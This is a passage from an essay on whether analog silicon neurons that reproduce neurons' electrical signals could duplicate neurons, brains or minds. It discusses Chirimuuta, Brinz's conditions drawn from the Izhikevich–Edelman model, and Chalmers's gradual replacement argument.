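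This is a good reason to expect that a brain's chemistry contributes to its function. It is weaker evidence about any particular ability, and Chirimuuta cites a drastically simplified model of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Her conclusion also concerns cost, and a copy with all of a brain's relevant causal powers would still be a duplicate even if it were absurdly expensive.

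Lerchner's appeal to physical constitution doesn't settle the case of the silicon neuron, since he doesn't specify which constitution would be enough.

### From a neuron's signals to a mind

Being a neuron and signalling like one are different target kinds, and a thing can belong to either without the other. If a physiologist adds tetrodotoxin to a dish of neurons, many of them stop firing, but they still make proteins and burn sugar, and they are still neurons. The silicon neuron fires but isn't a cell. Brinz makes a similar comparison with hearts. Researchers have 3D-printed hearts from human tissue that resemble real ones anatomically but can't function as hearts, while artificial hearts can do so without the tissue.

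What a brain does is a third kind. Brinz derives some conditions for duplicating a brain from a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which simulated a million neurons and half a billion synapses. The duplicate would need:

- vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons and synapses
- neuron-like parts that spike
- dynamics based on the transport of ions
- synapse-like parts that dopamine and enzymes regulate
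- connections that change over both short and long periods
- the right wiring between all these parts

He thinks existing technology meets each condition separately, except perhaps the last, but that no existing machine comes close to meeting all of them. The first claim may be too generous. His example of a machine with vast numbers of neurons is SpiNNaker2, which he says has up to 10 million "hardware neurons". Those are digital processor cores that run neuron models as software, so by his own definition they simulate neurons.

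These conditions are also stricter than some of the brain's tasks require. An electronic circuit without dopamine or enzymes can time the stimulation of a rat's vagus nerve to the rat's breathing. For a task like that, duplicating some electrical signals may be enough.

A circuit can pass a test of signalling without reproducing a neuron's role in learning, which is one of the most important things brains do. Suppose engineers replaced every neuron in a woman's brain with a circuit that matched the original's spikes perfectly in a ten-second test. She might be able to answer a question about her childhood, but if the circuits' connections never changed, she would form no lasting memory of having been asked. Adding plastic connections would help only if they changed in the right way, which in living neurons depends partly on chemistry.

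Errors can also have different effects in a network than in a single neuron. A copy that is slightly wrong on its own may be harmless if its neighbours correct it, as happened with the irregular electronic neuron in the lobster's circuit. In another network, one mistimed spike could set off many more. Testing neurons individually can't show which will happen.

A silicon neuron isn't a living neuron, but that doesn't prove that a brain built from such circuits couldn't see or plan. The BiVACOR artificial heart has a rotor instead of muscle, and it still pumps blood.

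Chalmers's gradual replacement argument, which moves from duplicated neurons to a duplicated mind, assumes chips that preserve everything about a neuron that affects its neighbours, including its chemical effects where they still matter. No analog silicon neuron does this. Chirimuuta has objected that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate, and that ordinary electronics couldn't provide one. If she is right, a silicon neuron that successfully copies a neuron's electrical signals still falls far short of the chip in the argument.

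Even if the chips were perfect, measuring their voltages couldn't support the argument's premises about experience. The argument also gives analog chips no special role, because a digital chip with the right converters would preserve the organization just as well.
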